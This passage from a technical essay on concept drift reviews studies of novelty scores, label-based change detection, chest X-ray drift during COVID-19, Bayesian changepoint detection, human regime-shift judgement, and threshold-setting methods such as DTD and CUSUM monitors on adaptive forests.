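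3. Train a second discriminator to make the same guess from the input and the label together.
4. Test both on examples that neither has seen, and subtract the second one's average log loss from the first one's.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the correct answer. A discriminator that always gives old and new a 50% chance each has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If Z records whether an example is old or new, the method relies on the identity

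I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The left side measures how much the input and label together reveal about an example's origin. The first term on the right is the part the input reveals, and the second is what the label adds. The difference in step 4 estimates the second term.

Suppose damaged goods account for 10% of the shop's messages and the policy change moves them from delivery to returns. The messages look the same before and after, so the first discriminator does no better than chance, with a log loss of 0.693. For a damaged-goods message, the label shows whether it is old or new, so the second discriminator has no loss on these messages and an average loss of 0.624 across all messages. The difference of 0.069 is 10% of ln 2, matching the share of messages with a new label. Oda proves that this match is exact if the inputs have not changed and each input has only one correct label.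 If only the share of phone messages changes, the true difference is zero, because the label adds no information to the message.

In practice, the result depends on how good the discriminators are. If the first one is poor, the label may help the second only by supplying information the first should have found in the input. Oda constructed a case in which this produced a difference of 0.024, although the true difference was zero. More flexible discriminators removed the false signal. A poor second discriminator can instead hide a real change.

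Another limitation matters for new classes: the method can detect a change in labels only where old and new inputs overlap. No old message mentions a blue light, so the input alone shows that a blue-light message is new. Its label, whether "doorbell" or "delivery", adds no information about whether the message is old or new, and the method gives zero either way. Oda therefore recommends deferring the decision when the inputs differ greatly, but the shop would do better to read the labels directly.

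### Oda's tests on images

In *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, Oda (2026) used this method to test whether common novelty scores can distinguish new classes from input shifts. Oda measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen example from a new class gets a higher novelty score than one from a known class. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, examples from known classes tend to score higher than those from new classes.

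Oda treated five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as known and the other five as new. Three standard scores used only the images. Two, maximum softmax probability and energy, come from the classifier's outputs and reflect its confidence. The third, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes.

These scores distinguished new classes from unaltered photographs of known classes with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. The AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.57 when the photographs of known classes had altered brightness and colour. The comparison with labels reached 0.99 on this second task.

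The methods did not receive the same information, as Oda acknowledges. The label-based method had each batch's labels, which marked all new categories as "other". Anyone with those labels could have found the new classes by counting how often "other" occurred. The experiment is good evidence that labels contain the missing information, but not that an operator needs two discriminators to extract it.

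Oda repeated the test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with a much larger pretrained network. The input-only scores separated new classes from altered known ones with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.68, and the label-based method reached 0.98. This comparison is also uneven because the label-based method used whole batches, while the other scores used single images. If errors are independent, a score with an AUROC of 0.66 on single images can separate batches of 100 almost perfectly. The operator would still need to know how high the altered images score, and more strongly altered images would score higher.

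Distance-based scores also do not detect relabelling. When Oda swapped the labels of handwritten digits without changing the images, the Mahalanobis distance stayed the same no matter how many labels changed.

Another common test has the opposite weakness. It trains a small classifier on each of two datasets and then swaps the classifiers. If the swapped classifiers perform badly, the test treats the datasets as different tasks. When Oda rotated the digits by 90° and kept their labels, this test's score rose from 0.02 to 0.80, about the value it would give if 80% of the digits had received new labels. The label-based difference stayed within about 0.013 of zero, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it appears because rotated and upright digits overlap little in the network's features. In the CIFAR-100 test, rotations of 15° to 60° made old and new images so easy to tell apart that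 the method could hardly have detected a change in labels.

These errors affect systems that keep a pool of heads and add one when they meet a new task. Oda tested several rules for adding heads on a stream of digits that alternated between two labelling rules and included a period of rotated digits. The head-swapping rule often added unnecessary heads (a false-spawn rate of 0.246) and ended with an average of 11.3 heads. The label-based rule had a false-spawn rate of 0.044 and ended with an average of 2.7. The Mahalanobis rule did not respond to the second labelling rule.

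The most accurate rule in this test added a head when the error jumped. Its accuracy was 81%, about 7 percentage points higher than the label-based method's, which often deferred its decision. In a later test with abrupt changes, the two methods were almost equal, at 84.8% and 84.7%. On a stream with gradual and recurring changes, the error-based rule was 5 points less accurate. An ordinary error monitor may therefore be enough when labels are available and changes are abrupt.

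### What novelty scores respond to

Similar evidence existed before Oda's work. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set of 31,807 photographs from 637 categories missing from ImageNet-1K, a standard training set with 1,000 categories. They took the photographs from the larger collection behind ImageNet-1K, so that the new classes would differ in content but not in style. They then removed ambiguous categories by hand, because pairs such as "violin" and "viola" are often impossible to tell apart in a photograph.

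The study tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC of four scores for separating new classes from different kinds of images of known classes. ViM is a newer score that combines a network's features and outputs.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
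| Energy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

All four scores tended to rate a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one. The more recent scores were more sensitive to style than the simple confidence score and hardly better at finding new classes in ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, which had not learned any classes. Many scores still rated blurred photographs as new and noisy ones as familiar, so part of their response did not depend on what the network had learned.

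*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation, which is that neither feature-based nor uncertainty-based scores measure the probability that an input comes from a new class. Feature-based scores measure whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to assign.

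In one experiment, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Unlike the ambiguous blue-light messages, photographs of dogs contain enough information to distinguish them from cats, but the network could learn its three classes without keeping it.

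Li and colleagues estimated how much information networks lose in this way by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of four ImageNet networks. The oracle learned from labelled examples of both known and new classes, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even so, it could not fully separate the two on difficult test sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. A more flexible oracle might reduce it, so the figure is better read as an estimate than a strict limit.

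The oracle experiment also showed that even when the features contained the relevant information, the detector did not single out the useful ones. Choosing the most useful feature dimensions with the help of the new images improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best dimensions for one collection of new images made detection worse on others, so an operator cannot choose them before knowing what the new class looks like.

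A model's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of a new class. A photograph that shows several known objects can have several correct labels, so the model is unsure about it even though nothing in it is new. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated such photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models are also often confident about new classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, 14 models also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the images from new classes.

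Larger models reduce these problems but do not remove them. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally improves detection. But the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of over 5% from indistinguishable features on the ImageNet-OOD test.

### The case for using these scores anyway

Many operators need to know only whether they can trust a prediction. If the shop sends doubtful messages to an employee, the employee can handle both doorbells and lockers. Zhu and Zhang argue for this goal, called failure detection. They say a system should accept correct predictions, including those on altered inputs, and reject all others, whatever the cause.

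The results of Yang and colleagues support this reply. On mixtures of new classes and altered images of known classes, maximum softmax probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, but identified new classes with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.56. The score is therefore useful for deciding which predictions to check, but not for determining why they are doubtful. It will also miss confident errors on new classes.

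Combining several scores can reveal more about the cause of a change than using one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, for almost any single score, different changes in the data can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Its method, DISC, adds noise to an input, reconstructs it at many noise levels, and compares the results in several ways. A classifier trained on examples of each kind of change then identified the kind correctly in 71% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet, compared with about 20% for guessing. Combining ordinary novelty scores worked equally well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 34% on ImageNet.

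These results are consistent with the general argument, because the classifier received labelled examples of the changes it had to recognise. An operator who knows which changes to expect, such as blur from a dirty lens, can use this approach. It offers no guarantee for a new class or an input shift that resembles none of the examples.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

When COVID-19 arrived, a new disease and a change in known inputs occurred together. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, Canada. From March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy areas in both lungs became much more frequent. At the same time, fewer patients came to hospital with other diseases.

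The researchers monitored a model for detecting 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Its average AUROC, which measures how well it separated patients with each finding from those without it, stayed almost the same. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change, but only after a delay.

The stable AUROC does not rule out a new class. The researchers had software extract the true labels from radiologists' reports, using the same 14 categories as the model, and COVID-19 was not one of them. If the model found a cloudy area in the lung of a COVID-19 patient and the report mentioned one, the answer counted as correct. COVID-19 would therefore have been a new class for a model that identifies diseases, but might not have been for one that describes visible findings.

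The monitor's alarm could not distinguish the new disease from the change in patients either. Radiologists could see both changes clearly, but Kore and colleagues conclude that no trustworthy automated method exists for finding the cause of such drift. They recommend using alarms to decide when to collect labels and retest a model.

Even for that purpose, the monitor needed a lot of data. In a separate test, the researchers artificially raised the proportion of male patients. With samples of 500 images, the monitor detected no significant change even at the largest increase. With 4,000 images, it detected the change only when the increase reached 40%. The COVID-19 test used samples of 500, which may partly explain the delay.

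*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) reports a similar case from Massachusetts. A drift score rose around the state's emergency declaration in March 2020 and stayed high for the rest of the study. From May, the model got better at detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, although its performance on this finding had also varied widely before the pandemic. An operator who took the high score as proof that the model was failing would have been wrong about this finding.

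Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this problem with two public chest X-ray models. They altered the models' internal features only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and an output monitor raised none. When they altered the images themselves, for example with blur or noise, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Monitoring the outputs avoids alarms about changes that cannot affect the model's answers, but it can miss a new disease that the model classifies with high confidence as a known one.

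## Setting thresholds when the rate of change is unknown

The threshold formula for abrupt shifts requires the rate of change, which operators rarely know. They have to estimate it from the same noisy stream that the monitor uses.

### Why frequent change looks like noise

Suppose the shop's model mislabels 5% of messages under one policy and 15% under another. If a coin toss decided the policy for every message, each message would have a 10% chance of an error, independently of the others, exactly as it would under a model with a constant 10% error rate. The shop could not detect the changes with any amount of data. It can detect them only when a policy lasts long enough for errors to cluster. If each policy lasts for a few messages, the correlation between errors on consecutive messages is below 0.03, and the shop needs thousands of messages to distinguish it from zero.

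Rare changes are easier to see, but there are few to count. If the shop's records contain three policy changes in three years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.2 to 2.9 a year. This uncertainty does little harm by itself. A shop that assumes one change a year pays about 11% more than necessary if the true rate is 0.2, and about 2% more if it is 2.9.

It is riskier to estimate the rate by counting alarms, some of which are false. Let c be the best number of real shifts per false alarm, which the earlier formula gives as FI/D. A threshold set for an estimated rate e produces e/c false alarms per step. If the true rate is p, the operator counts about p + e/c alarms per step and takes this as the next estimate. After several rounds, the estimate settles at

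p / (1 − 1/c)

With c = 12.5, the estimated change rate is only 9% too high. But if false alarms are k times as common as the formula assumes, the estimate settles at p/(1 − k/c), and if k is at least c, it never settles. Each false alarm counted as a change raises the estimate, which lowers the threshold and produces more false alarms.

Some methods, such as Mazzetto and Upfal's adaptive window for gradual drift, avoid estimating the rate of change. Others include the rate in a probability model.

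### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced Bayesian online changepoint detection in 2007. It keeps a probability for every possible date of the latest change, instead of one running total. The run length is the number of observations since that change. The hazard rate, h, is the probability that a change comes before the next observation. It can depend on the run length, for example if management reviews the policy every twelve months. If the hazard rate is constant, it equals the change rate.

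In slightly rearranged form, the method works as follows:

1. Keep a list of possible run lengths with their probabilities, which add up to 1.
2. When an observation y arrives, take each run length r and calculate how probable y is, given the last r observations. Multiply this by the old probability of r and by 1 − h. The result is the weight of run length r + 1, since the run has continued.
3. Calculate how probable y is under a new concept, before any data from that concept. Multiply this by h. The result is the weight of run length 1.
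4. Divide all the weights by their sum to turn them into probabilities.

In symbols,

weight of r + 1 = (old probability of r) × (1 − h) × P(y | last r observations)

weight of 1 = h × P(y | no earlier data)

Unlike CUSUM, the method doesn't require the new distribution in advance, but it does require a prior describing what new concepts are likely to look like. It continues through any number of changes. The list of run lengths grows by one entry with each observation, so most implementations drop those with negligible probability.

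The hazard strongly affects the reaction to a single surprising observation. Suppose the share of "credit" messages that mean store credit has been 50% for a long time, with daily noise of 10 points. After a change, the new share would follow a normal distribution around 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points. One day the observed share is 80%, which is 18 times as probable if the share has just changed as if it has not. The table shows the result for three hazards after one day at 80% and after two consecutive days.

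| Hazard per day | Probability of a change after one day | New estimate of the share | Probability of a change after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/900 | 2% | 50.5% | 57% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 54.2% | 92% |
| 1/20 | 49% | 63.2% | 98% |

The estimate moves 2% of the distance to the surprising observation with a hazard of 1/900, and 44% with a hazard of 1/20. The hazard therefore acts as a gain, but the effective gain rises when surprising observations are similar to each other. After a third day at 80%, even the lowest hazard gives a 99% probability of a change.

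A wrong noise level can have the same effect as a wrong hazard. If the daily noise is 15 points instead of 10, an observed share of 80% is only 2.2 times as probable after a change as without one, so the evidence is about an eighth as strong. An operator who assumes 10 points of noise will react to that day much as if they had set the hazard eight times too high.

An operator can learn the hazard by running the method with several hazards in parallel and giving more weight to those that predict the data better. This works if the noise model is correct. But if a newsletter about store credit pushes the share to 80% for one day each month, and the model assumes normally distributed noise, a high hazard will predict those days better than a low one. The method will then infer a high hazard, although the underlying share has never moved.

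### How people use a known change rate

People also have to decide whether a surprising observation is noise or a change. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) measured how well people do this in three experiments. A computer drew from an urn of mostly red balls, but before each draw it could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. Participants knew the change rate and the contents of both urns, which was enough to calculate the right answer.

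In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. After every ball, they gave the probability that the switch had already happened, and the experimenters paid them according to their accuracy. The change rate was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per ball. The majority colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each urn, so a blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one. The correct probability depends heavily on both settings. If the first two balls are blue, the probability of a switch is 17% with a 5% change rate and a 60% majority, but 96% with a 20% change rate and a 90% majority.

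Massey and Wu predicted that people would pay attention mainly to the balls and too little to the system that produced them, which they call system neglect. People would then underreact most when changes are frequent and signals are clear, and overreact most when changes are rare and signals are noisy. This prediction compares conditions, so it could hold even if people underreacted in all of them, as long as they did so more in some than in others. Participants underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions.

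The simplest comparison in this experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. With the most frequent changes and clearest signals, a typical blue ball should have raised the stated probability by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. With the rarest changes and noisiest signals, it should have raised it by 6 points but raised it by 2. The shortfall in points is larger in the unstable condition, as predicted, but people made half of the right adjustment there and about 40% of it in the stable condition. Estimates from a fitted model are better evidence. A ball that should have multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5 multiplied them by about 2.1, and one that should have multiplied them by 9 multiplied them by about 5.5.

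Random mistakes could produce part of this pattern, because someone who should answer 100% can only err downwards. In the second experiment, Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 students sequences for which the right answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the probability of a switch was 41% both for three red balls followed by three blue ones in a stable, noisy system and for a mixed sequence with two blue balls in an unstable, clear system. Students still tended to answer too high in stable, noisy systems and too low in unstable, clear ones. Of 27 comparisons between conditions, 23 went in the predicted direction.

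In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning 9 cents per correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the best strategy, and changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. A student should predict blue as soon as the probability of a switch passes 50%. On average, students first did so at 11% in the most stable and noisy condition, but waited until 90% in the most unstable and clear one. The 90% figure exaggerates the delay, because a single blue ball in that condition raises the probability from well below 50% to about 70%, so even a perfect forecaster would start at roughly 75%.

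### Whether practice helps

Participants in the 2005 experiments saw a new system in every sequence, so they had little chance to learn any of them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 sequences each, all from the same system, and told them after every sequence when the switch had happened. The pattern weakened only slightly. In the last four sequences, 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the predicted direction. Over the whole experiment, students earned about 15% less than someone who calculated the exact probabilities.

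Most of the improvement occurred when signals were clear, which Li and colleagues attribute to the consistency of the feedback. They found the way of reacting that would have earned the most in one sequence and then applied it to the others. In an example with clear signals and rare changes, it earned an average of 76 cents across the sequences. In an example with noisier signals and more frequent changes, it averaged 22 cents and lost 64 in the worst case. An operator who adjusts a threshold after each incident could have the same problem, since the best response to the last incident may work poorly for the next.

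Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and estimated how they used the stated change rate. On average, participants treated a rate of 1% as if it were 3.7% and a rate of 10% as if it were 6.5%, shrinking a tenfold difference to less than twofold. How much they distorted the change rate did not correlate significantly with how much they distorted the clarity of the signals, although a sample of 30 could easily miss a moderate correlation. Sensitivity to the change rate was associated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and sensitivity to signal clarity with activity in a separate frontoparietal network.

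The reviewers' assessment, published with the study, lists other possible explanations for the behaviour. Participants may have adjusted every stated rate towards the average of the rates they met in the experiment, or avoided extreme answers. Adjusting towards the average would be sensible for someone who doubted the stated rate, but it cannot easily explain the results of Li and colleagues, whose students each met only one system. None of these experiments tested how people learn an unknown rate, but they suggest that telling operators the right rate will not be enough to make them use it fully.

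### One fixed threshold on different streams

Li and colleagues found that a simple rule comes close to the exact calculation. The rule adds a fixed amount to the probability after each blue ball and changes it by another fixed amount after each red one. The best amount to add was 5 percentage points in the most stable and noisy system, but 58 points in the most unstable and clear one. Someone who adds 25 points in both will overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

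A detection threshold that stays the same on every stream errs in a similar pattern. This is only an analogy, because people know the change rate and underuse it, while a fixed threshold doesn't depend on it at all. Massey and Wu describe earlier fixed-threshold models of human judgement as extreme versions of system neglect.

Suppose an operator monitors two daily measurements and raises an alarm when either differs from its usual level by more than 25 points. The first has noise of 10 points and jumps by 30 points once every 900 days on average. The second has noise of 3 points and jumps by 20 points once every 20 days.

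| Stream | Threshold | False alarms per real jump | Average time to an alarm after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare jumps, noisy | 25 points | 11 | 1.4 days |
| Rare jumps, noisy | 35 points | 0.4 | 3.2 days |
| Frequent jumps, clear | 25 points | Almost 0 | 21 days |
| Frequent jumps, clear | 12 points | 0.001 | 1 day |

On the noisy stream, a higher threshold would prevent nearly all the false alarms but delay detection by about two more days. On the clear stream, the shared threshold is so high that about half the time the next jump comes before the alarm for the previous one.

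A threshold in raw units, such as percentage points, does not account for the clarity of the signals or the change rate. A fixed CUSUM threshold accounts for signal clarity but not for the change rate. A fixed limit in Shiryaev's test can suit many streams if the operator supplies the right change rate for each.

### Dynamic Threshold Determination

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, Dynamic Threshold Determination (DTD), that adjusts the threshold without estimating the rate of change. DTD can be added to most existing detectors. It processes labelled data in chunks, and after each alarm it compares three candidate models based on different assumptions about the alarm.

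Suppose the threshold is 8, and the detector's statistic was 7.2 for the previous chunk and is 8.5 for the current one. The alarm starts a comparison between these candidates:

| Candidate | How DTD creates it | Assumption about the alarm | Threshold if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early drift model | Adapts the model from one step earlier to the previous chunk | Too late | 7.2 |
| Reactive drift model | Adapts the current model to the current chunk | On time | 8 |
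| Previous model | Keeps the current model without a reset | False | Just above 8.5 |

"Adapts" usually means a drastic change. A naive Bayes classifier or a decision tree starts again from the new data, and a neural network loses its final layer and retrains. The three candidates then run side by side for a few chunks, three by default. Meanwhile, DTD uses the predictions of whichever candidate was most accurate on the latest chunk. At the end, DTD keeps the candidate with the best average accuracy, along with its threshold. The comparison roughly triples the computation while it lasts.

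DTD thus evaluates an alarm by whether acting on it improved accuracy, which is closer to what an operator wants than the number of true and false alarms. But it learns only from alarms. If the threshold rises too far, the detector raises no alarms, so DTD makes no comparisons and cannot discover the changes it is missing. It also needs labels promptly for every candidate's predictions. And a candidate can win the comparison by luck, which Lu and colleagues give as the usual reason when DTD reduced accuracy.

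### What DTD achieved on the Airline stream

The most striking result comes from a stream of 58,000 flights, split into 58 chunks of 1,000, for which a model predicts delays. The detector HDDM-W, which tracks a weighted average of errors, raised 36 alarms at its standard threshold, and the naive Bayes classifier it controlled was right 48.64% of the time. With DTD, the detector raised three alarms and the classifier was right 58.31% of the time.

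This is good evidence that the standard setting caused overreaction. Each alarm made the classifier start again from 1,000 flights, each described by 679 features, and with 36 alarms it rarely had time to learn from more. But nobody knows when the flight data changed, so we can't tell from the drop to three alarms how many of the original 36 were false.

The gain also depended heavily on the model and how it trained. The table shows accuracy on the same stream with the same detector.

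| Model | Training | Standard threshold | With DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | On every chunk | 48.64% | 58.31% |
| Naive Bayes | Only after alarms | 48.62% | 49.88% |
| Decision tree | On every chunk | 61.11% | 61.55% |
| Decision tree | Only after alarms | 61.92% | 62.20% |
| Neural network | On every chunk | 60.55% | 64.59% |
| Neural network | Only after alarms | 61.81% | 62.28% |

A decision tree at the standard threshold did better than naive Bayes with DTD, so the choice of model mattered more than the threshold. DTD reduced accuracy from 55.62% to 52.17% when used with another detector, HDDM-A, and a naive Bayes classifier that trained only after alarms.

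Across seven other streams and eight versions of the detectors, DTD improved accuracy in most cases, usually by one or two percentage points. Some gains were much larger, such as on the artificial stream Sine, where DTD with the KSWIN detector raised a neural network's accuracy from 77.74% to 94.14%. Varying the length of the comparison from one to ten chunks had little effect.

Lu and colleagues mostly compared DTD with the thresholds that each detector's inventors had recommended. Their results therefore show that DTD often improves on a standard setting, but not that it improves on the best fixed threshold for a stream. Simply raising HDDM-W's threshold might have given much of the same benefit. They tested one detector, PUDD, at three fixed thresholds. On the flight data, with a neural network that trained on every chunk, all three versions were slightly more accurate without DTD.

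### What the theorems prove

Lu and colleagues also present three theorems in support of changing thresholds. The first is that perfect detection may not give the best accuracy, since resetting a model for a blip, or very brief change, can lower accuracy more than missing it would. This is correct, and a good reason to judge a monitor by more than its alarms.

The second theorem is that no single threshold is best for every stream. The proof compares a stream where a new concept arrives and stays with one where the same concept disappears after one observation. A low threshold is better for the lasting change, and a high one is better for the brief change. But the two streams are identical up to and including the first observation of the new concept, so a threshold that adapts to past data would have the same value in both at that point and could not be right for both. The example therefore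 applies to DTD as much as to a fixed threshold.

The third theorem is the one that Lu and colleagues use to justify DTD. It compares the best sequence of thresholds for a stream with the best fixed threshold:

best accuracy with a sequence of thresholds ≥ best accuracy with one fixed threshold

The inequality would hold even if accuracy had nothing to do with drift. A fixed threshold of 8 is also the sequence 8, 8, 8 and so on, so the set of sequences contains every fixed threshold, and the best sequence cannot be worse than the best fixed threshold.

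The theorem also supports no particular algorithm, and gives DTD no more support than a rule that picks thresholds at random. The best sequence is the one someone would choose after seeing every label. DTD has to choose each threshold before it sees the data the threshold will apply to, and the theorem doesn't limit how far DTD can fall behind the best sequence, or even behind a fixed threshold.

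The proof's stronger claim is that changing thresholds are strictly better whenever different parts of the stream have different best thresholds. The argument for this claim has two gaps. First, several thresholds can be equally good on one part of a stream, so a single value may be best on all parts even if the thresholds chosen in the proof differ. Second, the proof adds up the best results for each part as if the parts were separate, but a model enters each part with whatever it learned or discarded in the one before.

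A useful guarantee would limit the loss of an algorithm that cannot see future data. Khodadadian's result for several parallel trackers does this by bounding how much worse their weighted average can be than the tracker with the best single gain. DTD has no such bound, so only the experiments support it.

### Thresholds calibrated on shuffled data

Another way to choose a threshold is to run the detector on data without change and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. This requires no estimate of the change rate. A common way to get such data is to shuffle past data, which spreads any drift evenly over the whole record.

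Prati and de Faria tested thresholds of this kind on a detector that monitors how often a model recognises members of each class. They calibrated the detector so that only 5% of runs on shuffled data contained a false alarm. It worked well on shuffled data, raising an alarm in 90% to 98% of runs after they deliberately degraded the model's inputs. They then used the same thresholds on two streams in their original order, one of Australian electricity prices and one of airline flights. Alarms occurred in 68% to 99% of these runs, even though no change had been inserted.

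If alarms arrive at a constant rate, this means about 22 to 90 times as many alarms as intended. An operator who wants one false alarm for every 12.5 real shifts and estimates the change rate by counting alarms would then enter the runaway loop of falling thresholds.

Part of the reason is that neighbouring observations depend on each other. Electricity prices that are hard to predict at noon are often still hard to predict at half past twelve, so errors come in clusters. Shuffling breaks up the clusters, which leaves the average error rate unchanged but makes moving averages of the errors much steadier than in the real stream.

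Prati and de Faria measure this effect with a factor κ, by which dependence multiplies the variance of a moving average:

κ = 1 + 2 × (sum over all gaps d of α^d × ρ_d)

Here ρ_d is the correlation between observations d steps apart, and α is the fraction of its weight that an old observation keeps at each step, or one minus the gain. With α = 0.98, the moving average is as precise as a plain average of 99 independent observations. For errors on the electricity stream, κ is 8.8, so the moving average is only as precise as a plain average of about 11 independent observations. Its standard deviation is three times the value used in calibration. An alarm limit set at three standard deviations is therefore only about one true standard deviation from the mean, and the moving average crosses it by chance about 31% of the time instead of the intended 0.3%.

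The other reason is that the streams contain real drift besides the inserted changes. Electricity markets and flight schedules changed during recording, but the experiment counts an alarm as false unless it follows an inserted change, so some of the "false" alarms were probably correct.

To separate the two causes, Prati and de Faria corrected the detector for dependence and kept the same thresholds. They estimated κ from the whole record after subtracting a slow moving average, so that long-term drift would not count as dependence.

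| Stream | False alarms, uncorrected | False alarms, corrected | Detections, uncorrected | Detections, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 99% | 22–25% | 91–97% | 9–29% |
| Airline flights | 73–78% | About 50% | 91–95% | 60–81% |

The correction removed many false alarms but left the false alarm rate far above 5%, and on the electricity stream it prevented most detections. Estimating κ from only the first 600 steps, as an operator with a new monitor might, still left false alarms in 56% to 74% of runs, because that record is too short to capture the slower correlations. Calibrating directly on data in native order eliminated the false alarms, but the detector then missed almost all of the inserted changes.

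Ongoing drift raises the calibrated threshold because the calibration treats it as noise. If a stream moves constantly, a threshold high enough to ignore its usual movement will also ignore a new change of the same size. Shuffling whole weeks instead of single observations is a possible compromise. It preserves the clusters within each week, so the threshold allows for them, but removes slower drift, so the monitor can still react to it. The operator must choose the block length, which determines the movements the monitor ignores. For example, a shop will get alarms about the Christmas rush if it shuffles its messages by the week, but not if it shuffles them by the year.

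## Models that adapt while they are being monitored

Even a well-chosen threshold detects a change only if errors stay high long enough for the CUSUM total to reach it. A model that learns from every new label removes those errors itself. Suppose the shop's model updates after each label, and its error rate after the policy change stays at 15% for only 60 labels before returning to 5%. The CUSUM total rises by about 0.07 per label and reaches 4.2, less than half the threshold of 9.2, then falls back to 0 over the next 80 or so labels. The shop never gets an alarm because the model adapted to the new policy so quickly.

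Quality-control statisticians call a similar problem "forecast recovery". Successive measurements in a factory are often correlated, so engineers may monitor the errors of a forecast instead of the measurements. Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, calculated what happens to these errors when the average measurement jumps by c. In one of their models, the forecast is a fraction φ of the latest measurement plus a constant. The first forecast after the jump is wrong by c on average, but every later one is off by only (1 − φ)c, because it uses a measurement from after the jump. With φ = 0.95, the average error falls from c to 0.05c in one step, so most of the evidence of the jump is in a single observation.

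A tracker with a constant gain a recovers more slowly. Its average errors after the jump are c, (1 − a)c, (1 − a)²c and so on, which add up to

c/a

With the shop's gain of 0.095 and a jump of 30 percentage points, a monitor that adds up errors has an expected total of at most 316 points, however long it runs. A monitor that needs 400 points to raise an alarm would therefore do so only by chance.

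### An adaptive forest and its monitor

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict in the Adaptive Random Forest, a popular classifier for data streams. Its ten decision trees vote on each label. Each tree keeps learning from new examples and has its own ADWIN detector. When a detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background, which replaces the old one if the detector then confirms the change. Minato and colleagues added an external CUSUM monitor that tracked the errors of the whole forest.

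Their main test used artificial points with two features, whose label depended on whether the sum of the features exceeded a boundary. They moved the boundary at a known step. Moving it further produced a larger error jump Δe, which is the immediate rise in the error rate before the forest adapts. They calculated Δe from theory because the forest recovered too fast for them to measure it reliably. After a jump of 0.50, the error rate averaged over a window of later observations was only about 0.02 higher.

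This version of CUSUM counts excess errors:

new S = max(0, old S + e − p₀ − δ)

Here e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, p₀ is the normal error rate, and δ is a tolerance of 0.01. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold λ. If the error rate jumps by Δe and stays there, S rises by Δe − δ per step on average, so an alarm takes about λ/(Δe − δ) steps. For a jump of 0.33 and a threshold of 25, that is about 78 steps.

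The forest meanwhile needs some number of steps, W, to bring its errors back to normal. If W is shorter than the time to an alarm, the evidence stops arriving too early, and Minato and colleagues call the monitor "starved". Luck can still carry S over the threshold, so they prove a condition that allows for it. If S starts at s₀, the monitor misses the burst of errors with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

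λ ≥ s₀ + (Δe − δ)W + √[(W/2) log(W/ε)]

The term (Δe − δ)W is the average evidence from the burst, and the square root is a margin for chance. With a jump of 0.33, a threshold of 50 and S starting at 0, the monitor will miss the burst at least 95% of the time if the forest recovers within about 96 steps. A later alarm is still possible because S will eventually cross any threshold by chance, but an alarm long after the recovery doesn't indicate when the data changed.

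### Why a larger shift can be harder to detect

With a threshold of 50, the monitor detected fewer than 1% of shifts, whatever their size. With a threshold of 25, it missed every shift that raised the error rate by less than 0.11. It missed only 8% of shifts when the increase was near 0.33, but 96% when the increase was 0.50. With a threshold of 8, it reliably detected increases above 0.15, but it raised far too many false alarms once the stream contained some ordinary errors.

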